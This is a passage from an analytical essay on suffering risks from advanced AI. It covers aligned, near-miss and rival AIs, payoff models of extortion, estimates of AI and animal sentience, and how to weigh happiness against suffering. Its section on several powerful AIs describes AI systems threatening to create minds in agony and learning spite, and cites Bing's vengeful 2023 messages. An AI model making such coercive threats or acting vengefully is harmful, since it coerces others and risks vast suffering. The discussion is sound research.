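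The two totals differ by only 18 units, which is less than several of the individual guesses. If simulations run for their own sake caused 50 units of suffering instead of 100, the AI with human values would cause about 32 units less than the other AI. The guesses are therefore too rough to establish which kind of AI would cause more suffering, but they illustrate why Tomasik doesn't assume that an aligned AI would cause less. They leave out near misses, which he discusses separately.

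### Several powerful AIs

Competition between AIs could create suffering even if nobody intended it. Gloor suggests that an AI surrounded by rivals would have to model other minds and react quickly to surprises, and that programs able to do this may be especially likely to be sentient. A single AI in full control could rely on simpler programs.

Rivals could also cause suffering on purpose, as a threat. In a hypothetical game, two AIs, A and B, each control 100 units of resources. Only A cares about suffering. B demands 30 of A's units and threatens to create minds in agony if A refuses. A would consider that as bad as losing 60 units, and carrying out the threat would use up 5 of B's units.

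| What happens | Payoff to A | Payoff to B |
|---|---|---|
| B makes no threat | 100 | 100 |
| B threatens and A gives in | 70 | 130 |
| B threatens, A refuses and B backs down | 100 | 100 |
| B threatens, A refuses and B carries out the threat | 40 | 95 |

If the game is played only once and both sides know the payoffs, the threat shouldn't work. If A refuses, B gets 100 by backing down and 95 by carrying out the threat, so B backs down. A can foresee this and refuse.

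B could change the outcome by binding itself in advance, for example with a program that automatically carries out the threat if A refuses. If A knows the program is real, refusing is worth 40 to A and giving in is worth 70, so A gives in and no suffering occurs. But A may not know whether the program is real, since B would describe it the same way if it were bluffing. If A thinks there is a 40% chance that it is real, refusing is worth 0.4 × 40 + 0.6 × 100 = 76, which is more than 70, so A refuses. If the program is in fact real, the suffering then happens, although both sides would have preferred another outcome.

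B can gain on average by taking this risk, even if A will probably refuse. If x is the probability that A gives in, binding itself is worth 130x + 95(1 − x) to B, which is more than 100 if x is above one in seven. A could protect itself by committing never to give in, but this deters B only if B learns of it before binding itself. If both sides commit before either knows what the other has done, and A has committed to refuse, B carries out the threat.

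B might also carry out a threat so that others believe its future threats. B loses 5 units now but gains 30 if one later victim gives in as a result.

DiGiovanni expects that superhuman AIs could fail to reach agreement for the same reasons as humans, to the extent that they behave as rational players in such games. He cites the political scientist James Fearon, who argued in 1995 that rational states may go to war because each hides what it would accept, or because neither can trust the other to keep a deal. The AIs might find ways around these problems. For example, if A could inspect B's code, it would know whether the threat was real.

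Spite would make threats credible without any special program. If B valued hurting A at 6 units, carrying out the threat would be worth 101 to B, more than the 100 it would get by backing down. DiGiovanni cites evolutionary models in which selection can favour agents that harm others, and suggests that AI training might favour them too. An AI could also learn vengefulness by imitating human writing. DiGiovanni's example is Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which produced vengeful messages in 2023.

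A hostile message from a chatbot is weak evidence about astronomical suffering, because the chatbot gives up nothing by writing it and harms no other AI. Researchers could learn more by having AI systems bargain with each other and counting how often they carry out threats even when doing so leaves them worse off. Even a high rate wouldn't show that far more capable systems would do the same, or that their victims would be sentient and numerous.

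A paperclip maximiser in A's place would lose nothing if B created minds in agony, so B would have to threaten its paperclips instead. Gloor concludes that threats to create such minds can arise only if someone has given an AI human values.

### Whether alignment work lowers the total

Alignment research, which tries to make AI systems do what people intend, could make an indifferent AI less likely but a near miss more likely. Tomasik compares near-miss risk to the Laffer curve, in which tax revenue rises and then falls as the tax rate increases. There would be almost no near misses without alignment research, because an AI's goals would be far from human values, and none with perfect research. The risk is highest somewhere in between, and nobody knows whether more research would now raise or lower it.

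Gloor expects most alignment failures to cause about as much suffering as an AI with random goals would, but thinks a few could be far worse. Overall, he judges alignment work to be roughly neutral or slightly helpful for reducing suffering if researchers pay little attention to the worst failures, and strongly helpful if they take care to avoid them. In later writing, he finds it hard to tell whether extra alignment work raises or lowers s-risk, and adds that AI companies would try to align their systems anyway.

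DiGiovanni thinks alignment work is unlikely to be robustly positive. It would make both an uncontrolled AI and the conflicts such an AI might start less likely. But an aligned AI might spread sentient life without preventing the suffering in it, and alignment could also help cruel people or lead to near misses. He thinks research on preventing conflict between AIs is arguably a safer choice.

Neither gives a probability of an s-risk for any of the four futures. When a reader asked whether anyone had assigned even rough probabilities to outcomes like these, Gloor replied that nobody had done so in any principled way. He does estimate that a future with close to the maximum possible happiness is about 40 times less likely than one in which space settlement leads to much less happiness. The second category includes dull futures as well as terrible ones, so his estimate is of little use for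 judging how likely s-risks are.

Invented numbers can still illustrate the effect of alignment work. In the table, "before" gives the probability of each future without some additional research. The research lowers the probability of indifferent AI by ten percentage points. In one case, nine of those points go to aligned AI and one goes to near misses. In the other, seven go to aligned AI and three to near misses.

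| Future | P(s-risk \| future) | Before | One point to near misses | Three points to near misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent AI | 10% | 30% | 20% | 20% |
| Near miss | 40% | 5% | 6% | 8% |
| Aligned AI | 5% | 35% | 44% | 42% |
| Multipolar | 10% | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| **P(s-risk)** | | **9.75%** | **9.6%** | **10.3%** |

The first total is 0.30 × 0.10 + 0.05 × 0.40 + 0.35 × 0.05 + 0.30 × 0.10 = 9.75%. The research makes an aligned AI more likely in both cases, but lowers the total slightly in one and raises it in the other.

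Let i, n and a be the probabilities of an s-risk under an indifferent AI, a near miss and an aligned AI. If n is the largest and a the smallest, the research lowers the total as long as the share of the moved probability that goes to near misses is below

(i − a) / (n − a)

In this example, the limit is 5/35, or about 14%. If near misses led to an s-risk only 15% of the time, the limit would rise to 50%. But if an aligned AI were as dangerous as an indifferent one, any shift towards near misses would raise the total probability of an s-risk.

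The probability of an s-risk in multipolar futures might also change. If successful alignment research gave threateners more AIs to extort, and this raised that probability from 10% to 11%, the total probability would rise by 0.3 percentage points, enough to turn the small decrease in the first case into a small increase.

These totals treat all s-risks as equally bad. If s-risks from near misses involved on average 100 times as much suffering as other s-risks, the research would reduce expected suffering only if fewer than about one in 800 of the moved points went to near misses. Someone who takes SignFlip seriously can therefore think that alignment makes s-risks less likely and still fear that it increases expected suffering.

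Research can also make near misses less dangerous, so Gloor's judgement depends heavily on how people do the research. He recommends that early AI systems remain open to correction and that their designers not yet try to specify human values in full. If such precautions cut the chance that a near miss leads to an s-risk from 40% to 20%, the total in the last column would fall from 10.3% to 8.7%, below its level before the research.

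## How likely future minds are to be sentient and how much they would count

The simulations an indifferent AI might run and the digital workers an aligned AI might use would add to suffering only if they were sentient. An estimate of expected suffering therefore also needs the probability that these systems are sentient and their moral weight if they are. For example, a trillion digital workers, each with a 10% chance of being sentient and half the moral weight of a human if so, would count in expectation as 50 billion humans.

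The 10% is the probability that the workers are sentient, not the share of them that are. If they all run the same kind of program, probably either all trillion are sentient or none are. Doubt about sentience lowers the expected amount of suffering and the probability of an s-risk, but not the size of the bad outcome if it happens.

### From indicators to a probability

Most published estimates give the probability of consciousness, which means having any subjective experience. Sentience also requires that some experiences feel good or bad, so it can't be more likely than consciousness. If a system has an 8% chance of being conscious, and a 50% chance of being sentient if it is conscious, then it has a 4% chance of being sentient.

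The best-known way of assessing AI systems for consciousness starts from theories of the human brain. Butlin, Long and colleagues (2023) used such theories to derive fourteen indicators, properties that would make an AI system more likely to be conscious. *When Should We Protect AI?* (2026) lists the theories: recurrent processing, global workspace, higher-order, predictive processing and attention schema. Recurrent processing theory, for example, links consciousness to signals that loop back instead of passing through once, and engineers can check whether a system has such loops.

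The method assumes computational functionalism, the view that performing the right computations is enough for consciousness, whatever the hardware. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that Butlin and colleagues adopted this as a working hypothesis because it makes the question testable. They found no strong candidate for consciousness among the AI systems of 2023, but no obvious technical barrier to building systems with many of the indicators. *Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research* (2025) quotes their conclusion that if functionalism is true, people could realistically build conscious AI in the near term.

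In *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model*, Shiller, Duffy and colleagues (2026) try to turn a list of indicators into a probability that a system is conscious. Their model combines 13 "stances" on consciousness. Some are scientific theories, and others are looser views, such as the view that a system is probably conscious if talking to it feels like talking to a person. The model has 206 indicators, such as whether a system is carbon-based or represents itself. These are evidence for 20 broader features, such as intelligence, and each stance specifies how strongly each feature counts for or against consciousness.

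Every system starts with a 1 in 6 probability of being conscious, or odds of 1 to 5. Suppose a stance treats a feature as strong evidence of consciousness and as rare in unconscious systems. Finding the feature multiplies the odds by about 6.7, raising the probability to 57%. Finding that it is absent multiplies the odds by about 0.3, lowering the probability to under 6%. After applying all the evidence, the model averages the stances' results, weighting each by how plausible 13 experts found the stance.

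| System | Lowest stance | Highest stance | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 0.60 | 0.96 | 0.85 |
| Chickens | 0.20 | 0.82 | 0.49 |
| Language models of 2024 | 0.02 | 0.57 | 0.08 |
| ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s | – | 0.03 | 0.006 |

The stance based on complex thinking gives the language models their 57%, and the stance based on similarity to living organisms gives one of their two 2% results. Chickens score best on biology and on controlling a body, and poorly on complex thinking.

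Shiller and colleagues chose a starting probability of 1 in 6 because it makes differences between systems easy to see, and they think it would be a mistake to conclude that these language models had an 8% chance of being conscious. They have more confidence in the direction and strength of the evidence, which multiplies the odds of consciousness by about 0.43 for the language models, 4.6 for chickens and 28 for humans. If that 0.43 holds for other starting points, a starting probability of 50% should fall to about 30%, and one of 1% to about 0.4%.

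The data are also thin. Sixteen experts assessed the language models, but only six of them assessed every indicator, and two experts assessed chickens. The model treats indicators of the same feature as independent evidence, although a single ability may produce several of them, so it may count some evidence more than once. The language models assessed were from 2024, so the results don't cover the reasoning models that came later.

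*From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) presents a second Bayesian model, which assesses current language models at five levels of description and weights each level equally. The probability that they are conscious is 39.7% if the evidence is interpreted as an optimist about AI consciousness would interpret it, but 0.5% under another interpretation. For the same number of systems, expected suffering would be about 80 times as large under the first estimate as under the second.

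The philosopher David Chalmers gave rough credences, without a formal model, in *Could a Large Language Model be Conscious?* (2023). He thought it reasonable, on mainstream assumptions, to have a low credence that the GPT systems of the time were conscious. For future systems with the properties those systems lacked, he thought a credence of at least 50% would not be unreasonable. He warned against taking the numbers too seriously and said he leans towards thinking consciousness is more widespread than the mainstream holds. He also cited a survey in which 39% of respondents accepted or leaned towards the view that future AI systems will be conscious, 27% rejected or leaned against it, and 29% were neutral.

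### If only living things can be conscious

Some researchers reject functionalism. Biological views, which draw on the philosopher John Searle's 1980 work, hold that consciousness depends on particular properties of living neural tissue. The neuroscientist Anil Seth won the 2025 Berggruen Prize for an essay arguing that consciousness belongs to living systems rather than to computation, as Digital Minds Newsletter's *The Vatican, AI Legal Personhood, and Claude's Constitution* reports. Integrated information theory instead identifies consciousness with a system's physical causal structure, so two machines running the same program could differ in whether they are conscious.

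Chalmers thought it reasonable to give at least a one-in-three chance that consciousness requires biology. If that chance is exactly one in three and the overall credence in conscious future systems is exactly 50%, the credence assuming biology isn't required must be 75%, since two thirds of 75% is 50%. The 50% already includes the doubt about biology, so reducing it by a third would count that doubt twice.

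Someone confident in the biological view can consider an s-risk from digital minds very unlikely. Suppose that digital minds have a 10% chance of causing an s-risk if silicon can be conscious. Someone who is 99% sure that it can't would put the overall probability at 0.1%.

If there is only a 1% chance that silicon can be conscious, expected digital suffering falls by a factor of 100, but the digital total may be so large that this hardly matters. Bostrom estimated capacity for 10³⁵ biological lives and 10⁵⁸ digital ones. If both capacities were filled and the same share of lives suffered equally, a 1% chance would still leave an expected 10⁵⁶ conscious digital lives, 10²¹ times the biological number. Digital suffering would dominate unless the chance fell below one in 10²³, and current science can't justify such confidence that silicon can't be conscious.

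Even if we were certain that sentience requires biology, some s-risks would remain, such as the spread of wild animals to other planets. Some artificial systems might also still be sentient. Shiller and colleagues mention language models running on biological material as a possible future case for their model.

### What Rethink Priorities' welfare ranges measure

The most detailed published moral weights are in Rethink Priorities' *Welfare Range Estimates*, which covers 11 species of farmed animals. The researchers made assumptions about what pleasure and pain evolved to do, such as helping an animal learn or choose between options. They then listed over 90 traits that might indicate how strongly an animal feels, searched the scientific literature for each trait in each species, and combined the results in several models.

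The table gives eight of the species. A human is 1, and the lower and upper figures are the 5th and 95th percentiles.

| Species | Median | Lower | Upper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pigs | 0.515 | 0.005 | 1.031 |
| Chickens | 0.332 | 0.002 | 0.869 |
| Octopuses | 0.213 | 0.004 | 1.471 |
| Bees | 0.071 | 0 | 0.461 |
| Salmon | 0.056 | 0 | 0.513 |
| Shrimp | 0.031 | 0 | 1.149 |
| Black soldier flies | 0.013 | 0 | 0.196 |
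| Silkworms | 0.002 | 0 | 0.073 |

These numbers already include the probability that the animal is sentient, so multiplying the 0.031 for shrimp by a probability of sentience counts that probability twice. The numbers also include an adjustment for how fast the animal may experience time, which is one reason some upper figures are above 1. The adjustment is based partly on how quickly a light can flicker before it looks steady to the animal.

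The medians are much higher than weights based on neuron counts. If a black soldier fly has as many neurons as a fruit fly, counting neurons would give it a weight of about one in 860,000, roughly a ten-thousandth of Rethink Priorities' figure. The researchers explain that they assumed a difference between species only where they could cite evidence for one, and that many differences between humans and animals don't affect how intense a feeling is. Where evidence was missing, they counted that against the animals. They argue that rejecting hedonism might reduce the animal figures by about two thirds, but not by much more.

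They call the estimates placeholders and themselves find it implausible that bees rank above salmon. Their models record each trait as present or absent, although many traits come in degrees. In *Reasons To Be Skeptical Of Rethink Priorities's Moral Weights Project*, Brobin (2026) argues that many effective altruists trust the figures too much. The wide ranges support that caution. The upper figure for chickens is more than 400 times the lower one, so a calculation that uses only the median leaves out most of the uncertainty.

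There is no comparable table here for digital minds, and the method may not transfer to them. Shiller (2024), in *The Moral Two Envelopes Problem and the Moral Weights Project*, would not simply extend it to non-biological systems. A chicken's traits are evidence about its feelings partly because chickens and humans share ancestors and have similar nervous systems. A language model learns to write about pain from human text, so its writing is weaker evidence of feelings.

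### Why a digital mind might count for more than a human

A digital mind could have a much greater capacity for suffering than any animal. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) describes several ways such minds could gain more welfare than humans from the same resources. The paper is mainly about benefits, but most of the reasons apply to suffering too.

One reason a digital mind's suffering might count for more than a human's is speed. Computer chips switch millions of times faster than neurons fire, so Shulman and Bostrom think it likely that human-like digital minds could think at least thousands of times faster than people. A mind running at 1,000 times human speed would live through 1,000 subjective years in one calendar year. If subjective time is what matters, a calendar year of agony for this mind would be as bad as 1,000 years of similar agony for a human.

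In *Welfare and felt duration*, Mogensen doubts that subjective time matters in itself. He argues that no existing theory of what subjective time is makes this plausible, and that some plausible theories suggest it doesn't matter in itself. If only clock time counts, a clock year of agony is as bad for a fast mind as for a human.

Multiplying Bostrom's 10⁵⁸ lives by the speed of each mind would also count speed twice, because that total is already measured in subjective time. Running a mind twice as fast takes about twice the hardware, at least up to speeds well above human ones, so the same machines could run one mind at 1,000 times human speed or 1,000 minds at human speed. Either way, they would produce 1,000 subjective years per calendar year.

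Another reason is that designed minds could have more intense feelings than humans. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that, because evolution would not limit what these minds feel, they could feel pleasures as intense as the worst human torments, and possibly bliss or misery beyond anything humans can feel. Of their reasons, this one bears most directly on moral weight, but it is also among the most speculative because it depends on what produces intensity.

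The size of a mind may matter as well. They compare tiny minds, perhaps as simple as an insect or even a thermostat, with vast ones that do more computation than all of humanity. Which kind produces the most welfare from a fixed amount of computing power depends on how welfare grows with size:

- If it grows in proportion to computation, size makes no difference to the total.
- If it grows with the square root of computation, minds that are 10,000 times smaller produce 100 times as much welfare in total.
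- If it grows with computation to the power of 1.5, minds that are 10,000 times larger produce 100 times as much.

The exponents are invented, but Shulman and Bostrom argue that it would be a coincidence if human-sized minds were the most efficient. An estimate that assumes every digital mind is roughly human-sized could therefore be far too low, even if its figure for total computing power is right.

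The last reason is copying, which could turn a few digital minds into billions within a human lifetime. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* objects that this reason conflates two claims: that one digital mind could have more welfare than one human, and that digital minds together could have more than humanity. The distinction matters in the formula for expected suffering, where copying should count toward the number of beings, speed toward the duration, and only intensity toward the moral weight.

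### One model, many conversations

Copying also makes it unclear what to count. Suppose a company runs a copy of one language model on each of 1,000 clusters of chips, and each copy handles 100 conversations at once. If the system can suffer, there could be one sufferer (the model), 1,000 (the copies) or 100,000 (the conversations).

The philosophers Geoff Keeling and Winnie Street favour something like the last answer. According to Digital Minds Newsletter, they argue that the AI characters in conversations with people really have minds and are psychologically continuous. *We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind* is more sceptical. It separates the question of whether a system has the structures that theories associate with consciousness from the question of whether there is a distinct subject, with a boundary of its own, to have the experience. Even if a system had all fourteen of Butlin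 and colleagues' indicators, the second question could remain open, and we then couldn't use the indicators to decide whether to count one subject or 100,000.

Counting time instead of individuals avoids part of the problem. If 100,000 conversations run at a time, and each lasts ten minutes before another replaces it, there are 14.4 million a day. Whether these are 14.4 million short lives or 100,000 continuous ones, they contain 100,000 days of experience. The formula gives the same answer either way, provided the number of beings and the duration use the same unit. The difference would matter to someone who thinks death is bad in itself. Shulman and Bostrom think companies might keep deleting old minds and replacing them with newer versions, which would mean huge numbers of short lives.

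Measuring experience by time doesn't determine how many streams of experience are running at once. If the 100 conversations on a cluster form a single stream, the total is 1,000 days of experience instead of 100,000.

It is also unclear how to count identical copies. If a computer runs exactly the same simulation of a suffering person a million times, some would say there is a million times as much suffering. Others would say the repeated runs add nothing, because they contain no experience that the first did not. Shulman and Bostrom leave open whether an exact copy is a new person or another instance of the same one.

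Both views have strange consequences. Engineers sometimes run the same calculation on three processors to catch errors. If every run counts, doing this with a suffering mind triples the suffering. If repeated runs don't count, a torturer could run a million more identical copies without doing further harm, but making each copy differ in one trivial detail would make the harm a million times greater. Few digital minds would stay identical for long once they had different conversations, so the choice matters mainly for simulations run repeatedly from the same starting point.

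### A hundred times or a hundredth

Suppose an estimator has settled how many digital minds there are and is sure they are sentient, but is unsure how much each one counts. The estimator gives a 50% chance that a digital mind counts 100 times as much as a human and a 50% chance that it counts a hundredth as much.

| | If the digital mind counts for more | If it counts for less | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
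| Digital mind, with a human as 1 | 100 | 0.01 | 50.005 |
| Human, with a digital mind as 1 | 0.01 | 100 | 50.005 |

Both rows use the same beliefs, but the digital mind counts about 50 times as much as the human in human units, while the human counts about 50 times as much as the digital mind in digital units. An estimator using the first row would therefore help the digital mind, and one using the second would help the human.

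This resembles a puzzle about two envelopes, one of which contains twice as much money as the other. Someone who picks an envelope can reason that the other is equally likely to hold half or double the amount, so switching gains 25% on average. The same reasoning would then lead them to switch back.

The averages differ because the choice of unit determines which possibility has the larger total value. With the human fixed at 1, the two minds together are worth 101 if the digital mind counts for more and only 1.01 if it counts for less, so the first possibility dominates the average. With the digital mind fixed at 1, the totals are reversed and the second possibility dominates.

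Tomasik says in *Two envelopes problem for brain size and moral uncertainty* that the solution depends on whether the uncertainty is about facts or values. Suppose an estimator cares only about how often a certain process runs in a mind, and scientists have measured this in humans but not yet in digital minds. Then only the digital value is uncertain, so the correct average is 50.005 in human units.

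But two people could agree on all the facts and still disagree about how much a digital mind counts. In that case, each moral theory's numbers have meaning only relative to that theory's other numbers. Under the theory on which a human is worth 1 and a digital mind 0.01, multiplying both values by 10,000 doesn't change which choices are best. But when this theory is averaged with the other one, the human is now worth about 5,000 and the digital mind 100, so the human counts 50 times as much. Tomasik sees no correct way to choose the multiplier.

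He instead prefers a moral parliament, in which each theory controls a share of a person's resources in proportion to its credibility and the theories can bargain. In this example, half the budget would go to digital minds and half to humans, unless bargaining produced an outcome that was better on both theories. This approach guides action but doesn't give a single figure for expected suffering, so an estimator would have to report two totals. A trillion suffering digital minds would count as 100 trillion humans on one theory and as 10 billion on the other.

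Shiller defends using human units on the grounds that people know from their own experience how bad a migraine feels, and learning how chickens or computers compare would not make it any better or worse. If the estimator assumes that only pleasure and pain matter, the remaining question is the factual one of how strongly other beings feel. Michael St. Jules takes a similar position in *Solution to the two envelopes problem for moral weights* and applies it to artificial systems as well as animals.

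St. Jules quotes an example by Holden Karnofsky that supports this choice. Someone gives a 50% chance that a chicken counts 1% as much as a human and a 50% chance that it doesn't count at all. The chicken's average weight is then 0.5% of a human's. But if the chicken is the unit, the human counts either 100 times as much or infinitely more, so the human's average weight is infinite and therefore useless. The same problem arises with digital minds, since at present any of them might not be sentient.

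In the comments on Shiller's post, a user called titotal objected that an alien could follow the same procedure. If a human and an alien were equally unsure about each other, each would conclude that the other matters more. A digital mind could also follow the procedure. Lukas Finnveden added the case of a person who has lost all memory of pleasure and pain. This person has no reason to favour either side and would accept a penny to switch to helping humans. After feeling pain again and adopting human units, they would pay two pennies to switch back, and they could have predicted this net loss of a penny from the start.

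Shiller accepts that the result is a bit weird, but replies that the human and the alien have different evidence, since each knows only its own experience. He also questions whether the odds would stay equal. Suppose feelings come in only two strengths, 1 and 100, and each is equally likely for humans and for digital minds. If human feelings turn out to have strength 1, digital feelings are either equal or 100 times as strong. If human feelings turn out to have strength 100, digital feelings are either equal or a hundredth as strong. The odds of "100 times" and "a hundredth" are unequal in both cases because one of the two is always ruled out.

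The reply shows that the original 50–50 is a strong assumption, because it has to hold however intense human feelings are, but it doesn't show which odds are right. Human units seem best for the factual question of how strongly a digital mind feels. They don't settle how to compare pleasure and pain with other things that might matter, such as having one's preferences satisfied. For that, St. Jules suggests calculating separately with each human reference point and using something like a moral parliament to choose between the results.

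### Insects and very simple programs

Multiplying a small probability of sentience by a huge population gives the most extreme results for the simplest beings. Rethink Priorities sees no good argument for a probability below 1% for the invertebrates it studied. If each of the roughly 10¹⁹ arthropods in the world's soils had a silkworm's moral weight of 0.002 relative to a human, they would together count as 2 × 10¹⁶ humans, or 2.5 million times the present human population. Humanity would outweigh them only if their average moral weight were below a billionth of a human's.

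*Effects on microorganisms are much larger than those on animals and plants* takes the reasoning further and concludes that, on the assumptions behind the welfare ranges, effects on microorganisms are much larger than those on nematodes, which are much larger than those on humans and farmed animals. It also reports that Bob Fischer, who led the project, doesn't think the method applies to silkworms or anything as simple. If he is right, the weights aren't meaningful for soil arthropods either.

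Simple programs are an even harder case, because people can make as many as they like. ELIZA picked out keywords and replied from a script, and the Digital Consciousness Model gives it a 0.6% probability of being conscious. If someone ran 10¹⁵ copies, the expected number of conscious ones would be 6 trillion, about 750 times the number of humans alive.

Almost all of that number comes from the model's starting probability of 1 in 6. The evidence lowers ELIZA's odds by a factor of 20 to 30, so someone who started at one in a million would expect only 30 to 50 million conscious copies. The evidence about ELIZA doesn't favour either starting probability. The model was built to compare systems, and its 0.6% shows that ELIZA is a much weaker candidate for consciousness than a modern language model, but multiplying that figure by 10¹⁵ doesn't give a reliable estimate of the number of conscious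 copies.

The moral weight of a program also depends on why it might be conscious. If a view is so liberal that it attributes feelings to ELIZA, a script of keywords, then on that view a human brain might contain far more feeling than people suppose, because it does vastly more of the same kind of processing. An estimate that takes ELIZA's probability of being conscious from the liberal view and its moral weight from a stricter view will exaggerate how much ELIZA counts relative to a human.

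A low probability of sentience is not in itself a reason to leave a being out of an expected-value calculation. If everyone agreed that a certain kind of nerve cell was necessary and sufficient for pain, and biologists thought there was a 1% chance that each of 10¹⁹ insects had it, multiplying the two numbers would be an ordinary way to estimate how many insects feel pain. Ignoring probabilities below a cutoff of, say, 1% would also have odd results, since an insect with a 0.9% chance of feeling pain would count for nothing while one with a 1.1% chance would count in full.

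With very simple beings, however, the uncertainty is often partly moral. Shiller notes that Tomasik and Carl Shulman think the facts may not determine which states count as suffering, a view he finds more plausible for insects than for chickens. If Tomasik and Shulman are right, someone could know everything that happens inside an insect or a short program and still have to decide whether to call it pain. Averaging over the possible decisions brings back the two-envelopes problem, which the human unit no longer solves.

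Tomasik considers a compromise that gives some weight to each whole organism and some to the size of its brain. He finds it plausible that one human's suffering would count as much as similar suffering in perhaps thousands of insects. At 10,000 insects to one human, the soil arthropods would still count as 10¹⁵ humans. Anyone who accepts a ratio like this has to accept that insects dominate present-day suffering or find some other reason to think they don't, such as how little of their lives they spend in pain.

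## How much happiness outweighs a unit of suffering

Two people can agree about how many beings a future contains and how strongly each of them feels, but still disagree about whether that future is net negative if they weigh happiness against suffering differently. This moral exchange rate is easy to confuse with the physical ratio between how much happiness and how much suffering the same energy or computation can produce.

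Suppose a joule used to produce misery yields ten times as many units of suffering as a joule used to produce bliss yields units of happiness, and one unit of suffering counts for ten units of happiness. It then takes 100 joules of bliss to make up for one joule of misery. If a forecast already includes the tenfold physical difference, using 100 as the moral weight counts that difference twice and gives a ratio of 1,000.

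### What a joule of bliss or misery can buy

Shulman (2012), in *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?*, imagines computers that run emulated nervous systems on far less energy than brains use. He calls hardware optimised for pleasure "hedonium" and hardware optimised for pain "dolorium". According to Knutsson (2017), who quotes the argument to criticise it, Shulman expects by default that hedonium would produce as many units of pleasure per joule as dolorium would produce units of pain, because he sees no reason for designed minds to favour either.

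In animals, the worst pains seem stronger than the best pleasures, partly because one injury can reduce an animal's number of offspring by more than any single success can increase it. In an online discussion of Daniel's talk on s-risks, Shulman added another reason. Animals look for easy ways to get pleasure, so evolution had to limit how much pleasure they can get without doing anything useful. Food becomes less pleasant when they are full, play becomes boring, and human populations with access to alcohol evolve resistance to it. Pain needed no such limits because animals never look for extra pain. Shulman accepts that torture is easier to produce than bliss with present technology. But he thinks someone with fine control over a nervous system could strengthen pleasures until people would accept a second of the most intense pain in exchange for a second of pleasure.

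Tomasik is less sure what designed minds would be like. In Reducing Suffering's *Why organisms feel both suffering and happiness*, he writes that he is still very confused about why evolution uses both pleasure and pain. The answer affects whether engineers could build minds that run on "gradients of bliss", meaning varying degrees of pleasure and no pain. If learning requires only that better results feel better, signals of +5, +3 and +1 should work as well as +2, 0 and −2. But the second set uses weaker signals, so a designer might prefer it if strong feelings take more energy.

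Another participant in the discussion of Daniel's talk argued that an s-risk could be more than a million times as bad as extinction, because pain alone can ruin a life, while a good human life requires much more than pleasure. Christiano disagreed. He guessed that s-risks are about 100 times less likely than existential risks, and that the available ways of preventing them are perhaps 10 times less effective. On those numbers, s-risks deserve more effort than existential risks only if they are over 1,000 times as bad.

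Christiano also put the chance that good experiences can be as efficient as bad ones at more than 25%. Suppose some amount of energy can produce a million units of suffering, with a 25% chance that it can also produce a million units of happiness and a 75% chance that it can produce only one. Expected happiness is about 250,000 units, so the suffering is four times as large. Averaging the two possible ratios of suffering to happiness gives about 750,000 instead. This is the two-envelopes problem again, and four is the right answer only if the amount of suffering is known and the uncertainty is about how much happiness the energy can produce.

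The two also disagreed about how far our instincts count as evidence. People who give priority to suffering often discount the wish to live as evidence that life is good, because evolution would make animals want to live whatever the balance of pleasure and pain in their lives. Christiano replied that our horror of intense pain has a similar origin and should be discounted too. His reply weakens an argument for asymmetry, but it gives no reason to believe that H = D.

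The other participant worried instead that minds able to feel pleasure using so little energy might be so unlike us that we would not fully value their pleasure. Shulman compared this to a deaf person dismissing music. But whether to discount such pleasure is a moral question that measuring energy would not answer.

Even if H = D, a forecast for a real civilisation could include unequal amounts of happiness and suffering. Knutsson points out that the claim leaves out the effort of designing the hardware, and that dolorium might be easier to make. The claim also concerns total pleasure and pain per joule, so the most intense possible pain could still be much stronger than the most intense possible pleasure. Most future minds would probably be neither hedonium nor dolorium.

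### Three moral positions

Let H now stand for all the happiness in a future and S for all its suffering, and assume for the moment that both can be measured on one scale.

- **Equal weight:** the future's value is H − S.
- **Suffering weighted k times:** its value is H − kS, where k is a finite number greater than 1.
- **Lexical priority:** no amount of happiness outweighs some kinds or amounts of suffering. Of two futures, the one with less such suffering is better, and happiness matters only if they are tied on that.

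"Lexical" refers to the order of words in a dictionary, where the second letter matters only if the first letters are the same. In *Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian*, the philosopher Toby Ord divides lexical views into those that give any suffering, even a pinprick, priority over happiness and those that give priority only to suffering above a threshold. He also describes an "absolute" view, on which happiness doesn't count at all.

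A future with 1,000 units of happiness and 10 of agony is worth +990 if a unit of each counts equally. If a unit of agony counts 200 times as much as a unit of happiness (k = 200), that future is worth −1,000. On a lexical view that gives priority to agony, it is worse than an empty universe, and no amount of extra happiness would change that.

### Equal weight and the astronomical atrocity problem

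Ord's main argument against giving suffering extra weight starts from the trade-offs people make in their own lives, such as sprinting for a bus to reach the theatre on time or working hard to afford better food. He imagines that everyone wants to accept 5 units of suffering in return for 10 of happiness, measured by how much each contributes to the person's own wellbeing. If suffering counts k = 10 times as much as happiness, the trade has a value of 10 − 50 = −40, so the world gets worse although everyone in it is better off.

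In Center for Reducing Suffering's *Point-by-point critique of Ord's “Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian”*, Vinding argues that many of these trades are really ways of avoiding suffering, since exercise prevents ill health and an evening at the theatre relieves boredom. He also imagines people who refuse to accept 5 units of intense suffering in return for 10 of intense pleasure, and says that giving suffering and pleasure equal weight would in theory oblige them to accept. Ord could reply that their refusal shows the units were measured wrongly.

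A larger gap in the argument is that it concerns trades within one life. A person who accepts pain for a later pleasure experiences both, but in most s-risks the people who suffer are not the ones who are happy.

Equal weight faces its hardest case in what Vinding calls the astronomical atrocity problem, the question of whether enough happiness could ever justify atrocities on a vast scale. In *Suffering-Focused Ethics* (2020), Vinding adapts a question by Pearce and asks whether it would be right to accept an exponential increase in the number of beings tortured all their lives in exchange for a super-exponential increase in the number of extremely happy ones. As an illustration, suppose step n of this trade creates 2ⁿ tortured beings and 2 to the power n² happy ones. The tenth step then creates 1,024 tortured beings and about 10³⁰ happy ones. If each happy life is as good as each tortured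 life is bad, equal weight implies that the first step breaks even, with two beings of each kind, and that every later step is an improvement. Vinding believes most people would refuse the trade.

One reply is that nobody can picture 10³⁰ happy lives. Ord distrusts intuitions about such numbers because a million sufferers and a billion sufferers feel much the same to us. Another reply is that people object to using victims for others' benefit, whatever the benefit is. Vinding tests this by changing only the benefit. Torturing one person to entertain billions of television viewers seems plainly wrong, but torturing one person to save a crowd from worse torture seems much easier to defend, although both use the victim equally. This is good evidence that people care about what the torture achieves. It doesn't address Ord's concern about large numbers, which also applies to our judgement of the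 billions of viewers.

### Why choose any particular weight

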